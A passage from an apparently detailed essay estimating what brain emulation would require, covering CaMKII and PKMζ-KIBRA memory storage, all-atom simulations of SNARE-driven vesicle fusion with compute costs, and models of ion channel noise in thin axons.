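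*CaMKII T286 autophosphorylation is not propagated at basal Ca2+ levels* (Chao, Rumian and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways phosphorylation might outlast individual molecules. In the first, assemblies swap subunits, which the model in *Subunit exchange enhances information retention by CaMKII in dendritic spines* predicted would help a switch last longer. In the second, one assembly phosphorylates another, as *CaMKII autophosphorylation can occur between holoenzymes without subunit exchange* had reported. Chao and colleagues found that both can happen, but neither keeps phosphorylation going at resting calcium levels.

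This result does not quite refute the switch simulated by Miller and colleagues, in which each new assembly phosphorylates itself while PP1 is overloaded. Another result from the same study is stronger evidence against it. Potentiation needed phosphorylation at T286 only during its first few minutes, so the switch cannot be storing the memory after that.

In *Dissecting the molecular triggers of early and late long-term potentiation*, Wang, Schweizer and colleagues (2026) used light to turn CaMKII on or off in neurons in cultured slices of hippocampus. Turning it on strengthened synapses for at least 25 minutes, but the effect was gone when measured one and two days later. They then blocked CaMKII while making the sending and receiving neurons fire together, which normally strengthens the synapses between them. The synapses were no stronger after about 25 minutes but were stronger three days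 later. This late strengthening depended on two other enzymes, CaMKK and PKMζ.

### KIBRA and PKMζ

PKMζ (protein kinase M zeta) has no regulatory part to switch it off, so the amount present determines its activity. Strong stimulation causes a neuron to make more of it, but something has to keep the new molecules at the right synapses. In *KIBRA anchoring the action of PKMζ maintains the persistence of memory*, Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) identified the scaffold protein KIBRA as the tag that keeps them there. They used two drugs, ζ-stat and K-ZAP, that stop PKMζ from binding to KIBRA.

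In slices of mouse hippocampus, each drug reversed potentiation that was already three hours old, without measurably weakening synapses that had not been stimulated. After the researchers washed out ζ-stat, the potentiation did not return. This suggests the drug had removed the stored change rather than just hiding its effect.

The researchers also trained mice to avoid a section of a rotating platform where they received shocks. Either drug, given a day later, erased the memory. K-ZAP also erased a month-old memory, although individual PKMζ molecules last only hours to days. Mice treated with ζ-stat could still learn to avoid a new shock zone. *The Molecular Bond That Helps Secure Your Memories* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) includes an outside assessment that the evidence that memory storage needs this interaction is "a very convincing case".

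One long-standing objection was that mice bred without PKMζ can still form lasting memories. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues found in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial* that a closely related enzyme takes over. When they removed both enzymes from the hippocampus, potentiation faded after one to two hours and the mice lost long-term spatial memory but kept short-term memory.

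A bond between two short-lived molecules does not by itself solve Crick's problem, because the pair eventually separates and both molecules break down. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) describes modelling that predicts groups of at least three pairs could last much longer, because the remaining molecules would hold a place for each replacement. Like Lisman's switch, this system has two stable states, potentiated and unpotentiated.

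Hsieh and colleagues used the protein-structure program AlphaFold 3 to predict how the pairs fit together. In the predicted structure, ζ-stat blocks the contact between pairs, and in an experiment with five mice per group it erased a four-week-old memory. That fits the model, but nobody has yet observed these larger groups in a synapse, so Rudy is premature in declaring Crick's problem solved. The mechanism also does not cover every memory, because ζ-stat in the hippocampus did not remove mice's fear of a place where they had received shocks. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* also reports that both too little and too much KIBRA impair memory.

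### One bit and a failure rate

Suppose a molecular switch of some kind does hold a synapse's strength. In the simulations by Miller and colleagues, the time between failures follows an exponential distribution, apart from the brief transitions, so the chance of failure in the next hour is the same whether the switch has been on for a day or for ten years. An emulation can reproduce this without tracking which subunits carry phosphates. It needs one bit for the state, one failure rate for each direction, and a rule for how calcium changes the bit.

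Simulating the spontaneous failures would take almost no computing. If each switch lasted an average of 100 years, a brain with 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would have 130,000 to 320,000 failures per second, which a laptop could handle.

Other CaMKII models suggest that listing every configuration is unnecessary. *STDP in a Bistable Synapse Model Based on CaMKII* finds two stable states with as few as two connected subunits, and the subunit-exchange model needs only 15 states per ring. In *CaMKII activation and dynamics are independent of the holoenzyme structure*, Michalski and Loew (2012) go further and approximate the enzyme as having infinitely many subunits.

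Finding the right failure rate may be harder than computing with it. If each additional assembly doubles the switch's expected lifetime, a count that is off by ten changes the failure rate about a thousandfold. That error would ruin a model of a small synapse that relied on such a switch, but in a synapse with 30 assemblies it would only change the expected lifetime from a million years to a thousand.

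The shortcut is most likely to fail when a new signal arrives before the synapse has settled. For tens of minutes after a calcium pulse, the simulated CaMKII switch is easier to reverse. Phosphorylated subunits also release calmodulin more slowly, and *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII* predicts that this greatly prolongs their phosphorylation. A subunit with a second phosphate cannot bind calmodulin again until it loses that phosphate. Two synapses represented by the same bit could therefore respond differently to the same pulse.

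A modeller could fit the one-bit model to a set of test stimuli and still miss such effects. Even with only three options per minute (no calcium, a weak pulse or a strong pulse), there are 59,049 possible ten-minute histories. The fit could also fail under untested conditions, such as a fever or a drug that changes the reaction rates.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows that a synapse's present strength doesn't always reflect its history, so a single bit for "strong" or "weak" would leave out part of its state. Synapses with blocked CaMKII looked unchanged after 25 minutes, but something had already prepared them to strengthen over the following days. CaMKK had to remain active for hours after the stimulation, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the outcome depends on continuing network activity.

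The stored quantity may be better modeled as a number that changes over time than as a bit. *Interactions between calmodulin and neurogranin govern the dynamics of CaMKII* describes CaMKII as a leaky integrator, which adds up calcium signals and gradually loses the total. Tsokas and colleagues report that increases in PKMζ match the extent of potentiation, which suggests that the stored amount is graded.

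These problems call for more variables, but not necessarily hundreds of millions. Some synapse models, for example, combine several fast and slow variables. For CaMKII, five numbers would record how many subunits are in each of the five states, and 25 would record how often each ordered pair of states occurs in neighboring subunits. If that left out something important, an emulation could store the exact state of every CaMKII molecule and average only the fastest changes in shape. This would take about 10^21 FLOP/s for a resting brain.

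## The neurotransmitter release machinery simulated atom by atom

Every model described so far takes measured or guessed reaction rates as inputs, whereas all-atom molecular dynamics works from the forces on each atom. Biophysicists have used it to simulate the fusion of a vesicle with the cell's outer membrane, in which a few proteins and thousands of lipid molecules rearrange very quickly within a few nanometres.

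### Forces and femtoseconds

The forces come from a force field, which is a formula for the energy of the whole system given the positions of its atoms. A typical one adds up five kinds of term:

energy = bond stretching + bond bending + twisting around bonds + van der Waals attraction and repulsion + electrostatics

The first term treats each chemical bond as a spring, which is why the standard versions cannot break one. Modellers fit the spring constants, atomic charges and other parameters to quantum-mechanical calculations and laboratory measurements. The force F on an atom is the downhill slope of the energy at its position x. A common rule for moving an atom of mass m forward by one step Δt is the Verlet method:

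x(t + Δt) = 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + (F/m)Δt²

For a vibrating spring, this rule is stable only if the step is shorter than the spring's period divided by π. A bond between hydrogen and carbon or oxygen vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds, so a simulation becomes unstable at steps longer than about 3 femtoseconds and needs steps of about 1 femtosecond to be accurate. Most programs hold the lengths of these bonds fixed, which allows steps of 2 femtoseconds. Shifting some mass from heavier atoms to the hydrogens slows the remaining fast motions and allows steps of about 4 femtoseconds.

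Electrostatic forces take the most care to compute, because the force between two charges fades slowly with distance while the number of charges at a given distance grows. A program therefore cannot ignore distant charges, but a system of 5.2 million atoms has 1.4 × 10^13 pairs. A method called particle mesh Ewald splits the force into a part that fades within about a nanometre, which the program computes pair by pair, and a smooth remainder, which it computes on a grid with a Fourier transform. The work then grows as N log N for N atoms instead of N². With a cutoff of 1.1 nanometres, the program computes only about 1.5 × 10^9 pairs directly, or roughly one in 9,000.

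### Why more processors don't buy more time

A supercomputer can give each processor a small region of space, but it must compute the time steps in order, because each step starts from the positions the previous one produced. At every step, the processors must also send their neighbours the new positions of atoms near the borders, and the Fourier transform requires data from every processor.

These messages limit the speed no matter how many processors are used. *Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) collects the fastest simulations reported since 1964. Speeds rose with processor clock rates until about 2005, and since 2010 the fastest simulations on general-purpose machines have stayed at 10,000 to 100,000 steps per second. Researchers have used the extra processors to simulate larger systems and calculate forces more accurately. At 100,000 steps per second and 2 femtoseconds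 per step, simulating one biological second would take 160 years, even for a system of a few hundred atoms.

### A vesicle held against a membrane

Three proteins called SNAREs pull the vesicle and the outer membrane together. Synaptobrevin sits in the vesicle's membrane, and syntaxin-1 and SNAP-25 are attached to the outer one. They wind into a bundle of four helices that closes like a zipper towards the membranes. Two other proteins control the timing. Synaptotagmin-1 detects calcium, and complexin both restrains and assists release.

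Rizo, Sari and colleagues (2022), in *All-atom molecular dynamics simulations of Synaptotagmin-SNARE-complexin complexes*, built six systems of 1.7 to 5.9 million atoms, each with four SNARE bundles between two membranes. The systems ran on Frontera, a supercomputer in Texas, at 13 to 24 nanoseconds of simulated time per day. The production runs totaled about 3.1 microseconds.

The SNAREs drew two flat membranes together but made no progress towards fusion in 750 nanoseconds. Between a flat membrane and a vesicle 24 nanometres across, they produced a broad zone of contact. Similar zones seen in experiments fuse slowly, over seconds to minutes. Adding fragments of synaptotagmin and complexin appeared to hinder this broad contact. Rizo and colleagues suggest that these two proteins hold the SNAREs like a loaded spring until calcium arrives.

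Rizo, Sari, Jaczynska and colleagues observed fusion in a later set of simulations, reported in *Molecular mechanism underlying SNARE-mediated membrane fusion enlightened by all-atom molecular dynamics simulations* (2024). They extended the SNARE helices into the short linkers next to the membranes. The linkers helped the oily tails of lipids from both membranes meet, and the cluster of tails grew into a stalk and then a pore. This took less than 2 microseconds, but at a temperature of 350 kelvin (77 °C). In UT Southwestern's *Simulation reveals new mechanism for membrane fusion* (2024), Rizo said that further research must confirm that cells use this mechanism.

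The heat matters because fusion has to cross an energy barrier. *Dual-Ring SNAREpin Machinery Tuning for Fast Synaptic Vesicle Fusion* puts the barrier without SNAREs at about 30 k_BT, where k_BT is the typical energy of thermal motion. Fusion across a barrier of that height would be about 30 times faster at 350 kelvin than at body temperature. SNAREs lower the barrier, so the actual speedup was probably smaller.

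Rizo, Jaczynska and Rosenmund (2025), in *Evaluation of synaptotagmin‐1 action models by all‐atom molecular dynamics simulations*, tested the popular idea that synaptotagmin helps directly at the point of fusion. In five runs of 450 to 668 nanoseconds, it hindered fusion instead. Two membranes that were touching after 90 nanoseconds without synaptotagmin were still apart at that time when it was present. They conclude that synaptotagmin triggers release from a distance.

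### How much of release fits into a run

In fast synapses of the rat cerebellum, only 60 microseconds pass between the entry of calcium and the first current in the receiving cell. Rizo and colleagues infer that fusion may take just a few microseconds, which is short enough to simulate. *Why are so many fusogens rod-shaped?* disputes this, because the first current reflects the earliest vesicles to fuse rather than the typical one. Its much simpler model gives a random waiting time that averages about a millisecond. If that is right, a 2-microsecond simulation at body temperature would have a 0.2 percent chance of capturing fusion.

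The 2024 runs typically simulated 28 nanoseconds per day, with 5.2 million atoms on 40 of Frontera's nodes. At that speed, simulating the 60 microseconds would take six years, and a millisecond would take 98. The preparatory steps are slower. Zippering the SNAREs from the start takes seconds to minutes, according to *Dual-Ring SNAREpin Machinery Tuning*, and simulating one second would take 98,000 years. Synapses avoid this delay by zippering the SNAREs partway in advance, and the simulations likewise start from a partly zippered bundle.

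### Records for speed and for size

Two kinds of machine have exceeded the speed limit. Anton 3, which D. E. Shaw Research built only for molecular dynamics, can simulate 100 microseconds of a million-atom system per day on 512 nodes (Shaw and Moraes, 2021, *Anton 3*). The other, a Cerebras chip, covers most of a silicon wafer and holds 850,000 processor cores, so messages between cores never leave the chip. On it, Perez and colleagues reached 1.144 million steps per second for 200,000 atoms of metal, whose forces are short-range and need no Ewald sum.

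| Machine | Atoms | Simulated time per day | Computing time for one biological second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontera, 40 nodes | 5.2 million | 28 nanoseconds | 98,000 years |
| Anton 3, 512 nodes | 1 million | 100 microseconds | 27 years |
| Anton 3, 64 nodes | 24,000 | about 170 microseconds* | 16 years |
| Cerebras wafer | 200,000 (metal) | about 200 microseconds* | 14 years |

*Converted from steps per second, at 2 femtoseconds per step.

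Anton 3 can simulate a millisecond of a million-atom system in ten days, which makes simulating neurotransmitter release itself feasible. The seconds of preparation before release are still far out of reach. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center offers researchers an Anton 3 that simulates several million atoms at microseconds per day, according to Madrid's *NOW OPEN* (2025).

Other simulations hold the records for size. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Breaking benchmarks* describes a test on the Frontier supercomputer that simulated 466 billion atoms of water, including the long-range forces, and filled 95 percent of the machine's memory. *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy* (Suo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a materials simulation of 1.62 trillion atoms on 45,000 accelerator chips. At about 10^10 atoms per dendritic spine, these machines could hold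 47 and 160 spines, respectively. Everyday simulations are much smaller. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025) gives tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms as common for biomolecules.

### One spine and one brain

One biological second takes 5 × 10^14 steps of 2 femtoseconds, so simulating one spine for that long requires 5 × 10^24 atom updates. The 512-node Anton 3 would need about 270,000 years, assuming it kept its throughput on a system 10,000 times larger. The fastest engine for a single graphics chip, *Wisevolve Potential Engine* (2026), performs a median of 109 million atom updates per second on materials. At that rate, the simulation would take 1.5 billion years.

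Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 1,000 operations per update. With a cutoff of 1.1 nanometres, an atom in water has about 560 neighbours, or 280 pairs once each pair is counted only once. At roughly 40 operations per pair, an update takes about 10,000 operations, so the table gives both figures:

| System | Atoms | FLOP/s at 1,000 operations | FLOP/s at 10,000 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spine | 10^10 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^28 |
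| One such spine per synapse | 4 × 10^24 to 10^25 | 2 to 5 × 10^42 | 2 to 5 × 10^43 |
| Whole brain, 1.2 million cubic millimetres | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^43 | 6 × 10^44 |

The published 10^43 is therefore somewhat low for a whole brain, mainly because it counts molecules instead of atoms and rounds their number down.

No number of processors could do these calculations in real time, because each step would have to finish in 2 femtoseconds. Light travels only 0.6 micrometres in that time, about the width of the spine. Even a 3-gigahertz processor that completed a whole step in every 0.33-nanosecond clock cycle would run about 170,000 times slower than the brain.

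A slow simulation is possible in principle but hardly practical. At 200,000 atoms per chip, one spine would occupy 50,000 of the Cerebras chips. Simulating one second would take at least 14 years, and the chips, at 23 kilowatts each, would draw more than a gigawatt throughout.

### A whole bacterium in beads

Coarse-grained models reduce the computation by merging atoms into beads. In Martini, a widely used force field of this kind, one bead represents about four heavy atoms and their hydrogens, or four water molecules. A water bead therefore replaces 12 atoms, and the time steps can be about ten times longer. An, Sharma and Lindau (2025) note in *Using multiscale molecular dynamics simulations to explore the fusion machinery* that molecules also diffuse about four times faster than they should, so less time needs to be simulated. Together these factors reduce the computation roughly 500-fold,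 which would lower the estimate for a brain from 6 × 10^43 to about 10^41 FLOP/s.

*Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* used Martini to model JCVI-syn3A, the minimal bacterium whose growth and division other researchers have simulated with reaction kinetics. It assembled the whole cell at near-atomic resolution as a starting point for simulation. Simulating a 105-minute cell cycle would take 3 × 10^17 steps of 20 femtoseconds. Even at 100,000 steps per second, and allowing for the fourfold faster diffusion in Martini, this would take 25,000 years.

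Standard Martini models fix the bonds in advance, so the simulated bacterium cannot grow, digest sugar, copy its DNA or build a protein, however fast the simulation runs. The kinetic models include those reactions but leave out the forces between molecules, so *Dynamics of chromosome organization in a minimal bacterial cell* describes the two as complementary. A later Martini model, in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, shrinks the cell to half its real diameter to make it more manageable. It contains 7,193 proteins and only the metabolites that have Martini parameters.

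### Shortcuts that deliver rates

Coarse-graining also let researchers repeat the fusion simulations. An and colleagues ran each of their Martini systems ten times, whereas Rizo and colleagues ran each of their 2022 systems once. In preliminary runs with synaptotagmin attached at the site where it also touches complexin, a pore opened in five runs out of ten. When the researchers altered synaptotagmin's charges to imitate bound calcium, a pore opened in all ten. The same change made no difference at the attachment site that Rizo and colleagues favour. The two groups disagree about which site matters, and neither has simulated the complete machinery.

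Other methods, known as enhanced sampling, make rare events happen sooner. They add artificial forces, or swap configurations between copies at different temperatures, to help a system cross energy barriers. The modeller then corrects for this to calculate how probable each state is. Perez and colleagues warn that these methods are unsuitable for following dynamics over long times, because events no longer happen at their natural pace.

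A Markov state model keeps the natural dynamics but assembles them from many short runs. The modeller sorts the configurations into a limited number of states and counts how often the system is in state B a fixed time after being in state A. This gives a table of transition probabilities. Multiplying the table by itself gives the probabilities over times longer than any single run, as long as the next state depends only on the present one.

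Many short, separate runs can divide the simulated time among processors. If primed vesicles fuse after a millisecond on average, 10,000 runs of one microsecond each would catch about ten fusions, enough to estimate the rate to within about a third. At the speed of the 2024 runs, Frontera's roughly 8,000 nodes would need about five years to do this, and the result would be only the fusion rate from one prepared state.

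Machine learning also allows longer steps. The model in *Score dynamics* (2023) simulates very small molecules in steps of 10 picoseconds, 5,000 times the usual length. Steps this long leave out thermal vibrations, because the fastest motion a modeller wants to reproduce limits the step length. Even with these steps and 1,000 operations per update, a brain would need 10^40 FLOP/s, and a neural network uses far more than 1,000 operations per update.

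Machine-learned force fields are designed for accuracy instead. *SO3LR Tauri* (Kabylda, Brünig and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on 148 million small structures, with energies calculated from quantum mechanics. It can simulate bonds breaking and forming, including in enzymes, so methods like this could in principle show CaMKII attaching a phosphate. Each update takes 0.7 to 3.2 microseconds per atom, at least 75 times as long as with the *Wisevolve* engine. Another such model, *UBio-MolFM* (2026), takes 4.2 seconds to compute the forces on 109,000 atoms once. At that speed, simulating one nanosecond in one-femtosecond steps would take about seven weeks.

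Structure generators such as AlphaFold predict how proteins fold and fit together without simulating their motion. In *Guiding AlphaFold to predict how Munc13‐1 opens Syntaxin‐1*, Chattopadhyay, Xu and Rizo (2026) used AlphaFold to study how the protein Munc13-1 opens a folded syntaxin-1, a step that prepares the SNAREs for zippering. AlphaFold at first predicted that the two proteins would bind but that syntaxin-1 would stay closed, so the researchers had to try a shorter fragment designed to be less stable. A predicted structure can be the starting point for a simulation, but it doesn't show how fast the step happens.

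Except for the longer time steps and better forces, these methods produce structures, probabilities and rates, but an emulation also has to advance one particular synapse from its present state to the next. The rates are still valuable because a voxel or particle model can use them directly, and the lack of measured rates is one of the main obstacles to a complete model of a spine.

### Errors in the forces and unknown starting positions

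Rates depend exponentially on energy barriers. In discussing complexin, Rizo and colleagues calculate that an extra barrier of 7.2 k_BT would slow zippering 1,340-fold. If a force field's estimate of a barrier is off by one kilocalorie per mole, or 1.6 k_BT, the rate changes about fivefold. The medium-sized model by Kabylda and colleagues has an average error of 1.24 kilocalories per mole on one benchmark of how strongly small molecules bind to protein fragments. Part of such an error may cancel when a barrier is calculated as the difference in energy between two states. However, An and colleagues report that estimates of the barriers to fusion vary widely between force fields.

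The outcome can also depend on the modeller's assumptions. In some Martini simulations, the membranes fused within microseconds when the linkers between them and the SNARE bundle were rigid, but did not fuse in that time when the linkers were flexible. A much coarser model, which leaves out the water and can simulate milliseconds, produces fusion with flexible linkers. Experiments on the linkers have not settled which assumption is right.

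A simulation also needs a starting position for every atom, and nobody knows exactly how the proteins are arranged in a vesicle that is ready to fuse. Rizo and colleagues placed them by hand, guided by crystal structures and other experiments. Holes appeared in their first vesicle, which they patched with lipids until it was stable. They left out Munc13-1 and Munc18-1, two proteins that prepare the vesicle. Even less is known about how molecules are arranged in whole cells, and *Recent Progress in Modeling and Simulation of Biomolecular Crowding and Condensation* notes that most structural models of entire cells are of bacteria and similar organisms.

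An emulation would not need the true position of every water molecule. Two simulations of a liquid that differ slightly at the start lose all resemblance within picoseconds, so any typical arrangement would meet the softer standard for emulating a chaotic system. A brain scan would have to show which proteins are present, where they are, what they are bound to and which phosphates they carry, and the program could fill in the rest at random.

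A particle model needs roughly the same list as its input. Simulating the atoms would then add no information about one person's brain, only the physics that determines how fast each arrangement of molecules changes into the next. Two synapses with the same arrangement have the same rates, so a modeller could compute each rate once and reuse it across the brain. This works as long as the particle model distinguishes every arrangement whose rates differ enough to affect the synapse.

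## Ion channel noise and whether single-molecule events must be followed

Even with correct rates, an emulation must handle individual random events, such as one channel opening or one vesicle fusing. Random channel openings made the calcium spikes vary in the simulated Purkinje dendrite. In thin axons, randomness in a handful of channels can delay a spike (a nerve impulse) or start one by accident, which alters the signals neurons send each other.

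### About two open channels

A spike travels because sodium channels let current into the axon, and some of that current flows forward and raises the voltage ahead. The higher voltage opens sodium channels there, and the cycle repeats. Each channel opens and closes at random, with probabilities that depend on the voltage.

The spike's speed depends on the start of this cycle, when nearly all the sodium channels ahead are still closed. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) measured the current in a simulated axon 0.3 micrometres thick. One millisecond before the voltage reached half its peak, the forward current was about 4 picoamps, with a standard deviation of 2 picoamps. One open sodium channel passes roughly 2 picoamps, so about two channels were supplying the current.

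Each channel also has more effect in a thinner axon. In the 0.2-micrometre axon, given its electrical properties, a single sodium channel that stayed open could raise the nearby voltage by about 8 millivolts. In a 1-micrometre axon, the increase would be less than 1 millivolt.

The relative size of the noise follows from the axon's diameter d. The circumference grows in proportion to d, and the distance the current spreads grows with the square root of d. If channel density stays the same, the number of channels involved is proportional to d^(3/2). Random variation in a count, relative to its average, shrinks with the square root of the number, so

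relative noise ∝ d^(−3/4)

An axon of 0.2 micrometres therefore has 11 times fewer channels involved than one of 1 micrometre, and 3.3 times as much relative noise.

### What the noise does to spikes

Faisal and Laughlin simulated 2 millimetres of an axon 0.2 micrometres thick, the average for the parallel fibres of the cerebellum. They applied the same ten-second input 60 times and changed only the random numbers. The trials differed in four ways:

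- Extra spikes appeared spontaneously, about once per second.
- The timing of each spike varied, with a standard deviation of 0.38 milliseconds where it started and about 0.6 milliseconds at the far end.
- Some spikes split into groups across trials, arriving either early or several milliseconds later.
- A few spikes died out on the way, but fewer than 1 percent.

Part of the timing variation came from gradual changes in speed, and the rest from spikes suddenly jumping several hundred micrometres ahead to a place where a few sodium channels happened to be open. Over the 2 millimetres, the information carried by each spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6.

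Axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres conducted reliably, but in axons thinner than about 0.1 micrometres, spontaneous spikes drowned out the signal. Many of the brain's axons are between these two sizes. The local branches of cortical pyramidal cell axons average 0.3 micrometres thick, and a cubic millimetre of grey matter can contain up to 4 kilometres of them.

These results come from simulations, because such thin axons are very hard to record from. The same effects appeared with squid channels at 6.3 °C and rodent channels at about body temperature. They also persisted when most parameters were changed by 50 percent, unless the axon became too noisy to use or stopped firing. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that the noise exists than of its exact size. *Axonal Noise as a Source of Synaptic Variability* finds that the shape of the spike also varies in axons up to 1 micrometre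 thick. The shape affects how much calcium enters the axon terminal, and so how likely a vesicle is to fuse.

Vesicle release is a larger source of uncertainty about whether a signal gets across. Carlsmith cites release probabilities from below 0.1 to above 0.9 for a single release site. At a probability of 0.3, a site releases nothing for 70 percent of arriving spikes, whereas fewer than 1 percent of spikes fail in the axon. Additional sites can make a connection more reliable. Five independent sites, each with a probability of 0.3, would release at least one vesicle 83 percent of the time.

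### From one spike to behaviour

Small events like these can spread. London, Roth and colleagues estimated from recordings in rat cortex that one extra spike in a neuron causes about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to (*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, 2010). Carlsmith cites a large network simulation by Izhikevich and Edelman in which changing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the firing pattern within half a second.

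A single neuron can also affect what an animal does. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, made individual neurons in a touch area of the cortex fire, which induced a response in 5 percent of trials on average. Neurons that were probably inhibitory had stronger and more variable effects. Borst and Houweling (2018), in *Single-cell stimulation in barrel cortex influences psychophysical detection performance*, found that strong activity in one highly sensitive neuron can help an animal detect a touch.

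Other experiments found weaker effects. When Voigt, Brecht and Houweling (2008) stimulated single cells in the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex, animals responded no more often than without stimulation. Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues found that mice noticed cortical activity only when about 14 excitatory neurons fired together (*How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*). The single-neuron experiments also used trains of spikes, a much bigger disturbance than one channel opening.

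Still, a few ion channels could plausibly affect behavior. They can start a spike, a spike can cause dozens more, and one neuron's activity can occasionally change a decision. Someone who wants maximum detail could conclude that an emulation cannot safely ignore anything, however small.

### Why more detail would not reproduce the same course

The chain supports the claim that chance molecular events change what a brain does next. But an emulation that followed every molecule would still not repeat the original brain's chance events, because even an all-atom simulation would soon diverge from the original, as a model with random draws does. Extra detail can only make the emulation's probabilities more accurate, and those are all it has to match.

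There is also reason to expect that the exact sequence of channel openings doesn't matter. Sandberg argued in 2013, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that brains whose functioning depended on microscale properties would show "erratic and non-adaptive behavior". Thermal motion never repeats itself, so an animal that relied on one particular sequence could not recognise a predator it had seen before. If the parallel fibres of all the roughly 70 billion granule cells in a human cerebellum fired spontaneously at the simulated rate of once per second, the brain would already be coping with tens of billions of accidental spikes every second.

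Recordings by London and colleagues support this view. They calculated that the spread of small disturbances produces voltage fluctuations of a few millivolts that carry no information. To compute reliably, the cortex would have to use average firing rates or large, precisely timed bursts of input. They found that such bursts are very rare and concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly firing rates.

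Some circuits depend on precise timing. Carlsmith mentions barn owls, which locate sounds using spikes timed to a fraction of a millisecond. A circuit like this can work only if its noise is small, so a smooth model of its axons may be good enough. Recordings from frog and cat axons that are several micrometres thick and insulated with myelin show timing variations of only about 0.01 milliseconds.

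The argument from robustness covers only things a brain does reliably, though. A choice between two equally good options could depend on noise without doing any harm. The argument also doesn't show that the right probabilities are easy to compute. Carlsmith expects a simple random draw to be enough for vesicle release, but the neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him it was an open question whether the brain manipulates this randomness in more complicated ways.

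### What a fever reveals about precision

Temperature offers a rough test of how accurate the rates must be. Many biological reactions run two to three times as fast when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If that factor is Q, a change of ΔT degrees multiplies a rate by

Q^(ΔT/10)

A rise of 1 °C, about the size of the normal daily variation, speeds up such reactions by 7 to 12 percent, and a fever that adds 3 °C speeds them up by 23 to 39 percent. Some people with such a fever become confused, but most can still talk, recognise their families and remember their childhoods. These abilities therefore cannot depend on every reaction rate being right to within a few percent.

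A modeller's errors could be more harmful than a fever, because heat speeds up most reactions together and so partly preserves the balance between them. Warming by 10 °C makes channels open and close about three times as fast but increases the flow of ions through an open channel only about 1.3-fold, so a 3 °C fever shifts the ratio between these rates by nearly 30 percent. Cells may also have evolved ways to compensate for heat, which would not help with other errors. And a fever ends after a few days, whereas a wrong rate in a model of memory storage would do damage for years.

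Even so, the test counts against simulating atoms to get better rates. A rate computed from atomic forces can be off by a factor of five, far more than any survivable fever would change it. A rate measured in the laboratory to within 20 percent would be a safer input.

Faisal and Laughlin predict that cooling an axon makes it noisier, because channels that open by chance stay open longer. A brain that works normally at both 36 and 38 °C must therefore tolerate some change in noise.

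### Three ways to compute the noise

The most detailed of the usual methods is an exact Markov model, which tracks the number of channels in each state and simulates every transition between states with Gillespie's algorithm. In the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a potassium channel has four identical subunits and opens only when all four are open, which gives it five states. A sodium channel has eight states, and the two channel types together have 28 possible transitions.

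A Langevin approximation replaces individual channel transitions with a smooth average plus a random term at each time step, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of channels. At the standard squid densities of 60 sodium and 18 potassium channels per square micrometre, a resting membrane at 6.3 °C has about 85,000 transitions per second per square micrometre. A Langevin model with 10-microsecond steps makes 100,000 updates per second for the whole patch. If an update takes as much work as a transition, the two methods need about the same computation for 1 square micrometre, but for 100 square micrometres the approximation needs about 1/85 as much. The saving is therefore largest in patches with many channels, where the noise matters least.

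The method that needs the least computation does not simulate ion channels at all. The program draws a random delay for each spike when it starts, and when the spike reaches a synapse, another random draw determines whether a vesicle is released.

The table gives estimates of what each method would require for the thin axons of a human brain. If the brain has 600,000 cubic millimetres of grey matter, with 4 kilometres of axon in each cubic millimetre, it has 2.4 million kilometres of axon with about 2,300 square metres of membrane. The estimates assume squid channel densities, transitions 26 times as fast at body temperature, and 1,000 operations per transition or Langevin update. For the random draws, they assume 0.1 to 1 spikes per second at each synapse and 100 operations per arriving spike, the top of Carlsmith's range.

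| Method | Updates per biological second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Markov model | 5 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^24 |
| Langevin, in 20-micrometre compartments and 1-microsecond steps | 10^20 | 10^23 |
| Random draws for delay and release | 4 × 10^13 to 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 to 10^17 |

Real channel densities vary widely, so the first two figures could easily be off by a factor of ten. The exact model needs about half as much computing as Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for the entire metabolome. El Capitan could do the arithmetic for the random draws in real time, but those draws cover only axons and vesicle release.

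Finding the distribution from which to draw delays still requires running a detailed model at least once for each type of axon. Faisal and Laughlin needed several weeks of computing to simulate ten minutes of activity in 2 millimetres of axon with one set of parameters.

### Where the approximations work

The accuracy of a Langevin model depends on where the modeller adds the noise. *The What and Where of Adding Channel Noise to the Hodgkin-Huxley Equations* (Goldwyn and Shea-Brown, 2011) compared three placements with the exact model.

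**Noise in the current** is the simplest approach. The modeller adds a random current to the voltage equation and adjusts its strength until the firing looks right. This can work well for one patch of membrane under one set of conditions, but there is no general rule for setting the strength.

**Noise in the subunits** was popular for years, although it gives the wrong answer. The equations represent the open fraction of potassium channels as n⁴, where n is the fraction of open subunits. Adding noise to n treats the subunits as one common pool, whereas a real channel opens only when its own four subunits are open. For N channels, the variance of the open fraction should be

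n⁴(1 − n⁴)/N

but small fluctuations in n produce a variance of about

16n⁷(1 − n)/N

At rest, when n is about 0.32, the second formula gives only about a third of the correct variance. Late in a spike, when n is about 0.75, it gives two and a half times the correct variance. Both formulas depend on N in the same way, so adding channels does not reduce the relative error. This fits with what *Comparison of Langevin and Markov channel noise models for neuronal signal generation* (Sengupta, Laughlin and Niven, 2009) found: a Langevin model produced too little noise even with many channels, and so overestimated how much information a neuron transmits.

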